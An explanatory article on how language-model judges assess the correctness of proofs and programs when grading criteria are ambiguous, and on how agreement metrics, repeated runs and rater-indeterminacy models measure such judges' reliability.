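# Language Model Judges of Technical Correctness When the Criteria Are Ambiguous

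## What the judge is asked, and how a criterion comes to have several readings

A language model judge is a language model that assesses a piece of work against stated criteria. Developers first used such judges to rate other models' replies, and now also use them to decide whether a mathematical proof, a computer program or another technical solution is correct. Human experts can do this work, but there are few of them and a single proof may take them hours.

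A criterion is one condition that the work must meet, and it can have more than one reading, or defensible interpretation. It is ambiguous if two readings give different verdicts on the same work. When a panel of judges assess the same proof separately and disagree, it is often because some of them made a mistake. But if the criterion is ambiguous, judges on both sides may have applied it without error, and the majority verdict then depends on how many judges happened to take each reading.

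### What a judge receives and returns

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that judge code, describes the basic setup with a formula: J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q). J is the verdict, p is the programming task, r is the response being judged, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ joins the pieces into one prompt. In this setup, the model works from the text without running the program.

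Judges of proofs often get more information. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two settings. In the "Full" setting, the judge receives the problem, the proposed solution, a reference solution known to be correct, and a marking scheme, which is a rubric (a written set of criteria) that assigns points to steps of the proof. In the "Blind" setting, it receives only the problem and the proposed solution, and must decide for itself what a complete proof contains. In both settings it returns a grade from 0 to 7, the scale used in mathematical olympiads. A grading prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) requires a detailed assessment and a list of specific errors as well as a grade. When the criteria are ambiguous, the written assessment may show which reading the judge used, which a grade of 4 out of 7 cannot show by itself.

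The judge's instructions are part of the criterion. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt that describes the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and instructs the judge to accept other valid routes to the result. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt that instructs the judge to follow the marking scheme exactly, step by step. A valid proof by an unexpected method could earn full marks under the first prompt and lose points under the second.

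Some judges compare two solutions instead of grading either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives "yes" and "no" as typical options for a single piece of work, and "win", "tie" and "lose" for a pair. In a comparison, each solution gives the judge a reference point for the other, which leads to better agreement with people according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). But preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so ranking N texts takes on the order of N² comparisons, against N separate grades. The order, length and tone of the two texts can also sway the result. Single grading, though, is easier to fool with text written for that purpose.

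*RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates comparison mainly with collecting preferences, and single grading with tasks that need an absolute judgment, such as marking a student's solution. Judging correctness is a task of the second kind, because a judge that prefers one proof to another may be choosing between two wrong proofs.

### Where people use such judges

Qu and colleagues relied on judges at nearly every stage of their work on QED-Nano, a small model trained to write olympiad proofs. They assembled about 5,000 problems and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded QED-Nano's attempts against these schemes, and the grades served as the reward. Gemini 3 Pro also judged the two proof-writing benchmarks used to evaluate the trained model. If a criterion has two readings, the trained model will tend to learn whichever one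 the judge rewards.

Judges also screen proposed solutions before a person looks at them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The system's built-in verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, narrowed the output to 212 candidate answers, which human mathematicians then examined. For OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, a set of attempts at research problems, staff set up an exchange between the model that wrote the proofs and ChatGPT, partly for verification. With code, the judge replaces the person who would otherwise validate the program.

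Human experts or a proof assistant can check a proof instead of a language model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an evaluation of written proofs in which people did all the grading. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step mechanically. It can establish that the steps are valid, but not that the formal statement is the right one. Feng and colleagues point out that many problem statements in the Erdős database are flawed when taken literally, so an expert still has to decide whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem.

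### Four sources of ambiguity

**The problem statement has two meanings.** Erdős Problem 728 concerns how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The original wording left out conditions, including an upper bound on a + b − n, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) records that the literal statement is trivial without that bound. A proof of the trivial version is therefore correct only on the literal reading. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that an AI system's first proof settled one version of the vague statement, and that mathematicians on the database's forum decided to count it as a partial result.

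**A grade boundary is vague.** One of the grading prompts in *QED-Nano* classes skipping a step "that follows without much reasoning or manual work" as a minor mistake, usually worth one or two points. It classes omitting "algebra-heavy computational steps" as a major mistake, though it allows short computations to be omitted. If a proof leaves out five lines of routine algebra, two careful graders can agree on exactly what is missing and still disagree about whether the mistake is minor or major.

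Philosophers and linguists often distinguish this case from the previous one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, explain that an ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, whereas a vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with a fuzzy edge. They use "ambiguity" for both. This is practical for judging correctness, since either can lead to two defensible verdicts on the same piece of work. The remedies differ, however, because a definition picks out one of several meanings but can still leave borderline cases, even when it is detailed.

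**Criteria conflict and no rule ranks them.** *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two correct answers to a task that compares 66 with 11. Only answer A is complete, and only answer B is concise. A rubric that lists completeness and concision without ranking them does not determine a winner.

For each criterion k, let x_k be +1 if A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal, and let w_k be the criterion's weight, with the weights summing to 1. A's lead over B is the sum of w_k·x_k, which here is the weight of completeness minus the weight of concision. With weights of 0.35 and 0.15, A leads by 0.20. If the two weights are swapped, B leads by 0.20. Pan and colleagues hold that a rubric supports a winner only if every weighting it permits favours the same answer. They call it silent value completion when a judge names a winner without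 that support and does not declare the trade-off it used.

**A convention known to experts is left unwritten.** In number theory, "convolution" can mean two things. The additive convolution of two functions f and g at n adds up f(a)·g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, and the Dirichlet convolution does so over all pairs with a·b = n. A specialist usually knows from the context which one applies. Feng and colleagues did not give their system the conventions set out on the Erdős database, and they report that it commonly confused valid interpretations of technical terms, including "convolution".

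### An example: randomised quicksort

Suppose a programmer submits randomised quicksort to a panel of five judges, and the criterion is "runs in O(n log n) time". Quicksort puts a list in order by choosing one item, the pivot, moving smaller items in front of it and larger items behind it, then doing the same to each of the two parts. The randomised version chooses every pivot at random. A running time is O(n log n), where n is the length of the list, if it stays below some fixed constant times n log n for all large enough n.

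The running time, usually measured by counting comparisons between items, depends on which pivots happen to be chosen. In the worst case, every pivot is the smallest or largest item left, so each round removes only one item. The total is then (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows like n² and exceeds the bound.

The expected number of comparisons, averaged over the random choices, is much lower. The algorithm compares the items that end up in places i and j of the sorted list, with i before j, only if one of them becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them, which has probability 2/(j − i + 1). Summing this over all pairs gives roughly 2n ln n, which is within the bound. For a list of 1,000 different items, the expected count is about 11,000 comparisons and the worst case is 499,500.

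Three of the five judges take the criterion to mean expected time and pass the algorithm. The other two take it to mean worst-case time and fail it. Both readings are defensible, since expected time is the usual measure for randomised algorithms, but an unqualified bound on running time often means the worst case. All five judges agree about how the algorithm picks its pivots and about its expected and worst-case totals. The majority verdict is a pass, but replacing one of the three with a judge that takes the worst-case reading would change it to a fail. An agreement statistic computed from the verdicts alone would show the split but not its cause.

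Something similar has happened among human examiners in law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked the same Thai bar-exam essays using the same official regulation and model answers. Their marks were close where the regulation covered the case. However, the regulation has no rule for an essay that reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive section of the legal code. On such essays, two examiners gave between 6 and 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2, although the omission was plain to see.

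Language models, too, can agree on the particulars of two answers but disagree on which is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) covers 21 judges that compared pairs of answers, both overall and on a long list of attributes. When two judges agreed on every attribute for which both had stable judgments, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one. Some of the disagreement in the first group may come from noise or from qualities outside the list, so the 14.5% does not measure ambiguity.

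### Noise, mistakes and hard questions

Random variation can also cause a three-to-two split. Language models usually produce text by sampling, so the same judge may pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. People vary too, and Guerdan and colleagues separate three parts of that variation: real differences in how raters interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. Differences in interpretation count as real only if the raters would consistently endorse their interpretations when working carefully. Running a judge repeatedly helps expose noise, but its verdict may also change because it interprets the criterion differently each time.

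Lack of skill is another cause. A judge that fails quicksort because it believes the expected time grows like n² is wrong under any reading of the criterion. This can be hard for an observer to distinguish from ambiguity. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes raters who agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was wrong, but far less on whether the error belonged to a particular category of failure. The researchers had a second person rate the same items to find out whether the category was ambiguous or one rater was an outlier.

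A more skilled model makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot work out from a rubric how to rank criteria if whoever wrote the rubric never chose a ranking. When Pan and colleagues explicitly told models to withhold a winner whenever criteria conflicted, models with reasoning switched on broke the instruction in 2 of 9,720 judgments. In a separate test, where the rubric left the trade-off open, the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the premise behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

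A question can be hard without being ambiguous. Whether a given 300-digit number is prime has one answer, even if judges without a computer split evenly on it. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that a question is ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree most on the texts that also divide human coders, and takes this as a sign that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the coding instructions. That inference is plausible for labelling texts but weaker for proofs, because people and models will also disagree about whether a proof has a subtle gap, and that question has only one right answer.

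A better test is to state one reading explicitly in the criterion and ask the judges again. All five should pass the algorithm if the quicksort criterion specifies "expected" and fail it if the criterion specifies "worst-case". No rewording of "is prime" would make the judges agree about the 300-digit number.

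## How the reliability of a judge is measured

A judge is reliable if its verdicts stay the same when researchers run it again or reword the prompt, and if other judges reach the same verdicts on the same work. It is valid if its verdicts measure what the criterion's writer meant. Most tests compare a judge's verdicts with reference labels, the answers researchers treat as right, which come from experts, software tests or formal proofs. A low score may mean that the judge makes mistakes, or that it applies a different reading of the criterion from the one used for the labels.

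### Agreement with a reference label

Suppose a judge checks 100 claims, each with a proposed proof, and 10 of the claims are correct. The judge accepts 12 claims, of which 5 are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Incorrect claims | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which the judge's verdict matches the label, here (5 + 83)/100 = 88%. A judge that rejected every claim without reading it would score higher, at 90%.

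Separate rates for the two kinds of error are more informative. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect claims that the judge passes, which here is 7/90, or about 8%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct claims that it fails, which is 5/10, or 50%. Of the 12 claims the judge accepts, 7 (58%) are wrong, and this figure matters most to a mathematician who looks only at the accepted claims.

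That last figure depends heavily on how many of the claims were correct. If 50 of the 100 were correct and the judge's two error rates stayed the same, it would accept about 29 claims, and only 4 of those would be wrong. A judge that looks trustworthy on a benchmark where half the answers are correct can therefore accept more wrong proofs than correct ones when it screens attempts at open problems.

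Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge accepted claims at the same rate but at random. In the example, the judge accepts 12% of claims and 10% of all claims are correct, so p_e = 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Since p_o is 0.88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that rejects everything.

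*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes another definition of "chance", in which each rater tosses a fair coin, so p_e is 0.5. Under that definition, the same judge would score (0.88 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.76. A kappa is hard to interpret unless the study states which definition it used and how common each label was.

Kappa can also be very low when raters almost always give the same answer. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports that eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.027. Because the answers to that item barely varied, the low kappa doesn't show that the raters were careless.

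*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts judged two answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it agreed with the experts 85% of the time.

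Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. They put the chance level at about one third, since a judge can choose A, B or a tie, and at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest of the gap. The raw figure excludes every comparison that the human expert called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so picking a winner in one of those comparisons lowers only the judge's kappa.

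A judge's measured reliability also depends on the benchmark. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, in areas such as mathematics and coding, while MT-Bench tests preferences. Judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. How well a judge predicts preferences is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises a correct solution.

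### Grades and panels

Plain kappa counts a grade of 6 instead of 7 as a complete miss, just like a grade of 0 instead of 7. Weighted kappa gives each miss a penalty that grows with its size, often the square of the difference:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose an expert gives five proofs 0 out of 7 and five proofs 7 out of 7. Two judges each match the expert on eight of the ten. The first judge misses the other two by one point each, giving a 1 instead of a 0 and a 6 instead of a 7. The second judge misses by the full seven points, giving a 7 instead of a 0 and a 0 instead of a 7. Plain kappa is similar for both judges, at 0.67 and 0.60. If each miss is instead penalized by the square of its size, the first judge's average penalty is 0.2, compared with 23.3 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.99. The second judge's average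 penalty is 9.8, compared with 24.5, so its weighted kappa is still 0.60.

Weighted kappa suits vague grade boundaries, where careful graders often differ by a point or two. Graders can differ much more when a problem statement has two meanings. A complete proof of one version may earn 7 from a judge who reads the problem that way and 0 from a judge who doesn't, and weighted kappa gives that difference the maximum penalty.

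Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for verdicts or grades, and when some raters have skipped some items. It compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between raters on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings in the study. In the example with 100 claims, the judge's verdicts and the reference labels make up 200 ratings, 22 "correct" and 178 "incorrect". Two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 22 × 178/(200 × 199), about 0.197. The judge and the labels differ on 12 claims, so alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.197, or 0.39, almost the same as kappa. When a panel of judges is rated without reference labels, alpha measures only how much the judges agree with each other, which can be high even if they make the same mistakes.

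### Running the same judge again

A judge can also give different verdicts when it repeats the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. A question's flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the judge's most common one. If a judge chooses A 43 times, B 5 times and declares a tie twice, the flip rate is 1 − 43/50 = 14%.

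The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 8 of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so verdicts on clearly unequal answers should be steadier. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so a preference for whichever came first could have caused some of the flips.

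Taking the majority of several runs makes a judge more reliable, but the number of runs needed depends on the question. On average, a single run matched the judge's own 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs to 95%. For the 15 questions with a flip rate of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

Unstable questions need many more runs before the majority verdict becomes reliable. If a judge passes a proof on 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs is a pass about 97% of the time. If it passes the proof on 55% of runs, the majority is a pass only about 65% of the time with 15 runs and about 76% with 51.

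A stable majority shows which verdict a judge gives most often, but not whether that verdict is right. Suppose a judge takes "runs in O(n log n) time" to mean expected time on 55% of runs and worst-case time on the other 45%. With enough runs, the majority verdict on randomised quicksort will reliably be a pass, but the criterion is still ambiguous. Yagubyan calls the unstable questions "ambiguous" based only on their flip rates, which cannot distinguish a criterion with two readings from a close choice between two good answers.

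Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the deliberate randomness, since the model then always picks the most probable next piece of text. In Yagubyan's experiment, this cut the average flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed, and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. The remaining flips probably come from how cloud services run the models, such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but Ayyagari did not test this.

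The main judge in that experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but its overall comparisons of ten models barely changed because the differences largely cancelled out over hundreds of questions. This averaging doesn't help a mathematician who wants a verdict on one proof.

A consistent judge is not necessarily a good one. Norman and colleagues measured test–retest reliability, which is how well a judge agrees with itself when it assesses the same items again. Qwen 3 8B scored highest of the judges they tested this way, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. When it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge without position bias would choose each position 50% of the time. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. They therefore recommend that anyone validating a judge report kappa, swap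 the order of the answers, repeat each judgment at least three times and use at least two benchmarks. They had switched off built-in reasoning in seven of the models, which might do better with it on.

### What an ambiguous criterion does to the numbers

A judge can give the same verdict every time, have no position bias and still look inaccurate because the reference labels use a different reading of the criterion. Suppose three judges assess 100 programs against the criterion "runs in O(n log n) time". Forty programs meet the bound in both the expected and the worst case, 40 meet it in neither, and 20 are randomised programs that meet it only in the expected case. The first judge applies the expected-case reading without error, and the second applies the worst-case reading without error. The third also applies the worst-case reading but gets 10% of each group wrong. If the labels use the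 worst-case reading, the first judge scores 80% and the third scores 90%.

| Judge | Agreement with worst-case labels | Agreement with expected-time labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-time reading, no mistakes | 80% (κ = 0.62) | 100% (κ = 1.00) |
| Worst-case reading, no mistakes | 100% (κ = 1.00) | 80% (κ = 0.62) |
| Worst-case reading, 10% mistakes | 90% (κ = 0.79) | 74% (κ = 0.50) |

If the reference labels follow the worst-case reading, the flawless expected-time judge scores lower than the careless one. The expected-time judge has a false acceptance rate of 20/60, or 33%, even though it analyzed every program correctly. If the labels follow the expected-time reading, this judge makes no errors, and the flawless worst-case judge has a false rejection rate of 33%. The two flawless judges agree on 80% of the programs, and repeating the judgments will not change that figure.

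The list of misses is more useful here than the score. Measured against worst-case labels, the expected-time judge has 20 misses, all of them false acceptances of randomised programs. The careless judge has 6 false acceptances and 4 false rejections, spread over all three groups. A researcher can use a one-sided cluster like the first to decide which programs to look at, but it doesn't prove that the criterion is ambiguous, since the judge might not understand randomised algorithms. Readers can't make this check when a study publishes only a kappa.

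### Separating the quality of the work from the behaviour of the judge

All these measures start from the verdicts themselves. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of an exam question, starts from a model of how the verdicts arise. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven models that graded texts and images. They assume that each piece of work j has an underlying quality θ_j, and that a judge using prompt p gives it a score of at least k with probability

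P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

The threshold β_pk is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more, so a strict judge has high thresholds. The parameter α_p, unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, measures how sharply the judge separates work just below a threshold from work just above it. Choi and colleagues fitted the model to scores from an original prompt and three trivial variants, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each prompt had its own α and β, but each piece of work had the same quality under all four.

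They drew two measures of consistency from this. The first uses the spread in estimated quality among pieces of work that received the same score. The relative variation of that spread between prompts should be below about 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences instead of uncertainty in the estimates. It should be above 0.7.

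No model met both thresholds on all 20 criteria. On "correctness", which the judges rated on a five-point scale for chatbot replies, only Gemini 2.5 Flash met both, narrowly (0.10 and 0.72). In a follow-up test on dialogue, more detailed instructions made the models less sensitive to wording but barely raised marginal reliability.

The model handles ambiguity about how serious a mistake is better than ambiguity about what the problem asks. If two judges agree about what a proof leaves out but draw the line between a minor and a major mistake in different places, the model can give them different thresholds and keep the same quality θ for the proof. But a proof that is complete on one reading of the problem and worthless on another has no single θ, so the model would have to treat the difference in meaning as a difference in strictness or as uncertainty.

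### Disagreement hidden inside the reference label

Human reference labels often combine several ratings into one. For example, if the three examiners in the Thai bar-exam study gave an essay 7, 7 and 2, the median label would be 7, which would not show that the third examiner disagreed. Guerdan and colleagues recommend keeping more information by collecting response sets, which include all the answers each rater finds reasonable.

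Pooling human ratings can also make a judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and code readability. Earlier studies had compared the judge with the median human rating, but had compared individual raters with each other. This favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual raters' lapses and is easier to agree with.

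The effect appears in ratings of how well commit messages explain the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that the six human raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63, while agreement among the raters was only 0.40. He et al. then gave the humans the same advantage as GPT-4 by comparing each rater with the median of the other five. Human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap between GPT-4 and the humans was not statistically significant.

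Even with a fair baseline, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 on the summaries whose content divided the raters most, for both Java and Python code. The researchers suspected that this lead came from how they had selected the summaries. They had chosen ones on which the human raters disagreed, which guaranteed low agreement among the humans, but they had not used the judge's ratings in the selection.

To test GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead over human raters on divisive summaries, the study put a human rater in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two raters to decide which summaries were divisive. The human "judge" appeared to lead by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo measured the same way. Selecting summaries this way can by itself produce a lead as large as GPT-4-turbo's, so that lead is not evidence that the model judges disputed work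 better than people do.

Across all items, the best judge from each earlier study scored below the fair human baseline, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. The ratings concerned quality rather than correctness, but the selection problem would arise just as easily with proofs if a researcher selected those that divided human graders and then reported how well a judge matched the majority.

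### Whether a judge can replace a human rater

People don't agree perfectly either, so it makes little sense to require a kappa of 1 from a judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a standard based on how well individual people do. The test needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one human rater. On each item, check whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A draw counts for both.
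2. Compute the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more, and test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the result.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of raters against whom the judge succeeds, and the judge passes at 0.5 or more.

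Suppose the judge does at least as well as one rater on 80% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 85%. An allowance of 0.15 lowers the threshold for the judge from 85% to 70%, so the judge can pass even though it is slightly worse than the rater. Its score must also exceed 70% by more than chance would explain, which is difficult with few items. For cases where a single expert provides the reference, Calderon and colleagues give a variant that compares how closely the judge and the other raters match that expert.

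*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used both versions on answers to German law exams. It covered 45 answers to 15 exam tasks: 15 written by people unaided, 15 by people with AI, and 15 by a model. The person who had written the task graded each answer, and so did three of five reviewers, who didn't know where it came from. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, with a marking scheme modelled on German grading practice.

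Overall, the judge's grades were close to the reviewers' average, with a correlation of 0.76, and the judge was neither stricter nor more lenient on average. The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for the same answer typically differed by 24 points out of 100. Measured against the task author's grades, the judge had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written answers, which is a pass, but 0.00 on model-written answers with the same marking scheme.

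The samples are too small to settle the matter. With five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60 means that the judge won against three, and Nagl and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for that rate. The model-written group also had only 15 answers, against 30 in the human-written group, which appears to include those written with AI. A judge needs a significant result to win, so it is more likely to fail with fewer answers even if it grades just as well.

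However, other evidence suggests that the drop is real. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was lower on model-written answers (0.64 against 0.76), and the winning rates of all six judges in the study fell. Since most of the proofs and programs that language models judge also come from language models, a test on human-written work may be a poor measure of how these judges perform in practice.

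A newer version of the test works even when different people have rated different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human rating per item with the judge's and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human raters have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement may rise to 0.44 and alpha may fall to 0.56. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for the judge to preserve.

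An ambiguous criterion can make this test easier to pass. Suppose 70% of human experts take the expected-time reading of the quicksort criterion and 30% take the worst-case reading. Two experts chosen at random will agree about randomised quicksort 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always takes the expected-time reading will agree with a random expert 70% of the time. Replacing an expert with the judge therefore raises agreement. On such items the judge passes more easily than a typical expert would, even though it never gives the verdict that 30% of experts consider right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and they suggest running the test separately within each group, which for an ambiguous criterion requires knowing which reading each rater used.

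## Theory: what is lost when each rater must give one answer

An expert who knows that "runs in O(n log n) time" has two readings may consider both "correct" and "incorrect" reasonable verdicts on randomised quicksort. Most rating forms accept only one answer, and this forced choice leaves no record that the expert found both defensible. If people and language models tend to choose differently in such cases, comparing their answers can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

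*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) points out that both ambiguity and vagueness can leave an item with more than one correct response. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what is lost when each rater must even so give one answer, and tests how much this loss affects the choice of a judge.

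### From a rater's opinion to the recorded answer

The model follows a rater through three steps:

1. The rater considers one or more answers reasonable. These form the rater's stable response set, meaning the answers that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully.
2. The rater reports a response set. It may differ from the stable one, for example because the rater overlooked a reading.
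3. If the form accepts only one answer, the rater picks a member of the reported set.

For one item and a whole population of raters, this gives

O = F(Eθ)

The formula works from right to left. θ lists the share of raters who hold each stable response set. With the answers "correct" and "incorrect", there are three possible sets: only "correct", only "incorrect", and both. The table E accounts for rater error by giving the probability that a rater with a given stable set reports each of the three sets. Multiplying E by θ gives the share of raters who report each set. The table F gives the probability that a rater who reports a given set picks each answer from it. Multiplying F by the shares from the previous step gives O, the share of raters who give each answer under forced choice.

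Suppose 40% of raters consider only "correct" reasonable, 20% consider only "incorrect" reasonable, and 40% consider both reasonable. Then θ is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and if nobody makes a reporting error, Eθ equals θ. Raters who consider only one answer reasonable give that answer. If those who consider both reasonable pick "correct" a quarter of the time, the share of "correct" answers is 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 50%. If they pick it three quarters of the time, the share is 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 70%. The first result looks like an even split and the second like a clear majority, even though the raters understand the item the same way in both cases.

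Response sets do not depend on which answer undecided raters pick when forced to choose one. Of all raters, 80% include "correct" in their set and 60% include "incorrect". These figures add up to more than 100% because some raters include both.

Reporting errors can also shift the answers. Suppose a tenth of the raters who consider both answers reasonable overlook one reading and report only "correct". Eθ becomes (0.44, 0.20, 0.36). If the rest of these raters pick "correct" a quarter of the time, the share of "correct" answers rises from 50% to 53%, a small change compared with the 20 points that came from the selection habit.

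### Why forced choices cannot reveal the response sets

Very different populations can produce the same forced choices:

| Only "correct" reasonable | Only "incorrect" reasonable | Both reasonable | Undecided raters who pick "correct" | "Correct" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | none to count | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The raters in the top row disagree about the answer, and none of them considers the item ambiguous. The raters in the bottom row all agree that both answers are reasonable, and in effect choose one at random. Kappa and similar statistics cannot distinguish the two groups.

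Knowing how often undecided raters pick "correct" isn't enough to work out how many raters are undecided. If they pick it a quarter of the time and 50% of all answers are "correct", the undecided share could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. The shares of raters who favor "correct", favor "incorrect" or are undecided add up to 100%, so there are two independent unknowns, but we observe only the share of "correct" answers.

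Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that, even without reporting errors, a researcher can recover θ from O only if the task is fully specified, meaning that no rater ever considers more than one answer reasonable. The proof relies on F turning different values of θ into the same O. For example, a group that considers both answers reasonable and picks "correct" a quarter of the time gives the same share of "correct" answers as a group in which 25% consider only "correct" reasonable and 75% consider only "incorrect" reasonable. Adding raters makes the estimate of O more precise but does not distinguish the two groups.

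A researcher can avoid this problem by asking some raters both questions. In the example with an even split, 80% of the people who answered "correct" considered only that answer reasonable, and 20% considered both reasonable. Of those who answered "incorrect", 40% considered only that answer reasonable, and 60% considered both reasonable. Applying these rates to the forced choices gives the right share of undecided raters, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40%. Luke Guerdan's notes on the study's code suggest that about 100 such pairs of ratings are enough for a reasonable reconstruction.

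In one test, Guerdan and colleagues used 200 pairs, one per item, and applied the same conversion rates to every item. They report that this worked well for choosing between judges. However, the true rates depend on how ambiguous the item is. If raters split evenly over a hard question and none considers both answers reasonable, the rates from the example will still give an estimate of 40% undecided. The method can therefore work over a whole dataset without showing whether a particular disputed proof is ambiguous or merely difficult.

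### How a judge can match the answers and misrepresent the raters

A judge that assesses the same item many times also produces a distribution of answers. Here are two judges next to the human raters from the example, with undecided humans picking "correct" a quarter of the time:

| | "Correct" under forced choice | Response set includes "correct" | Response set includes "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
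| Human raters | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 70% | 80% | 60% |

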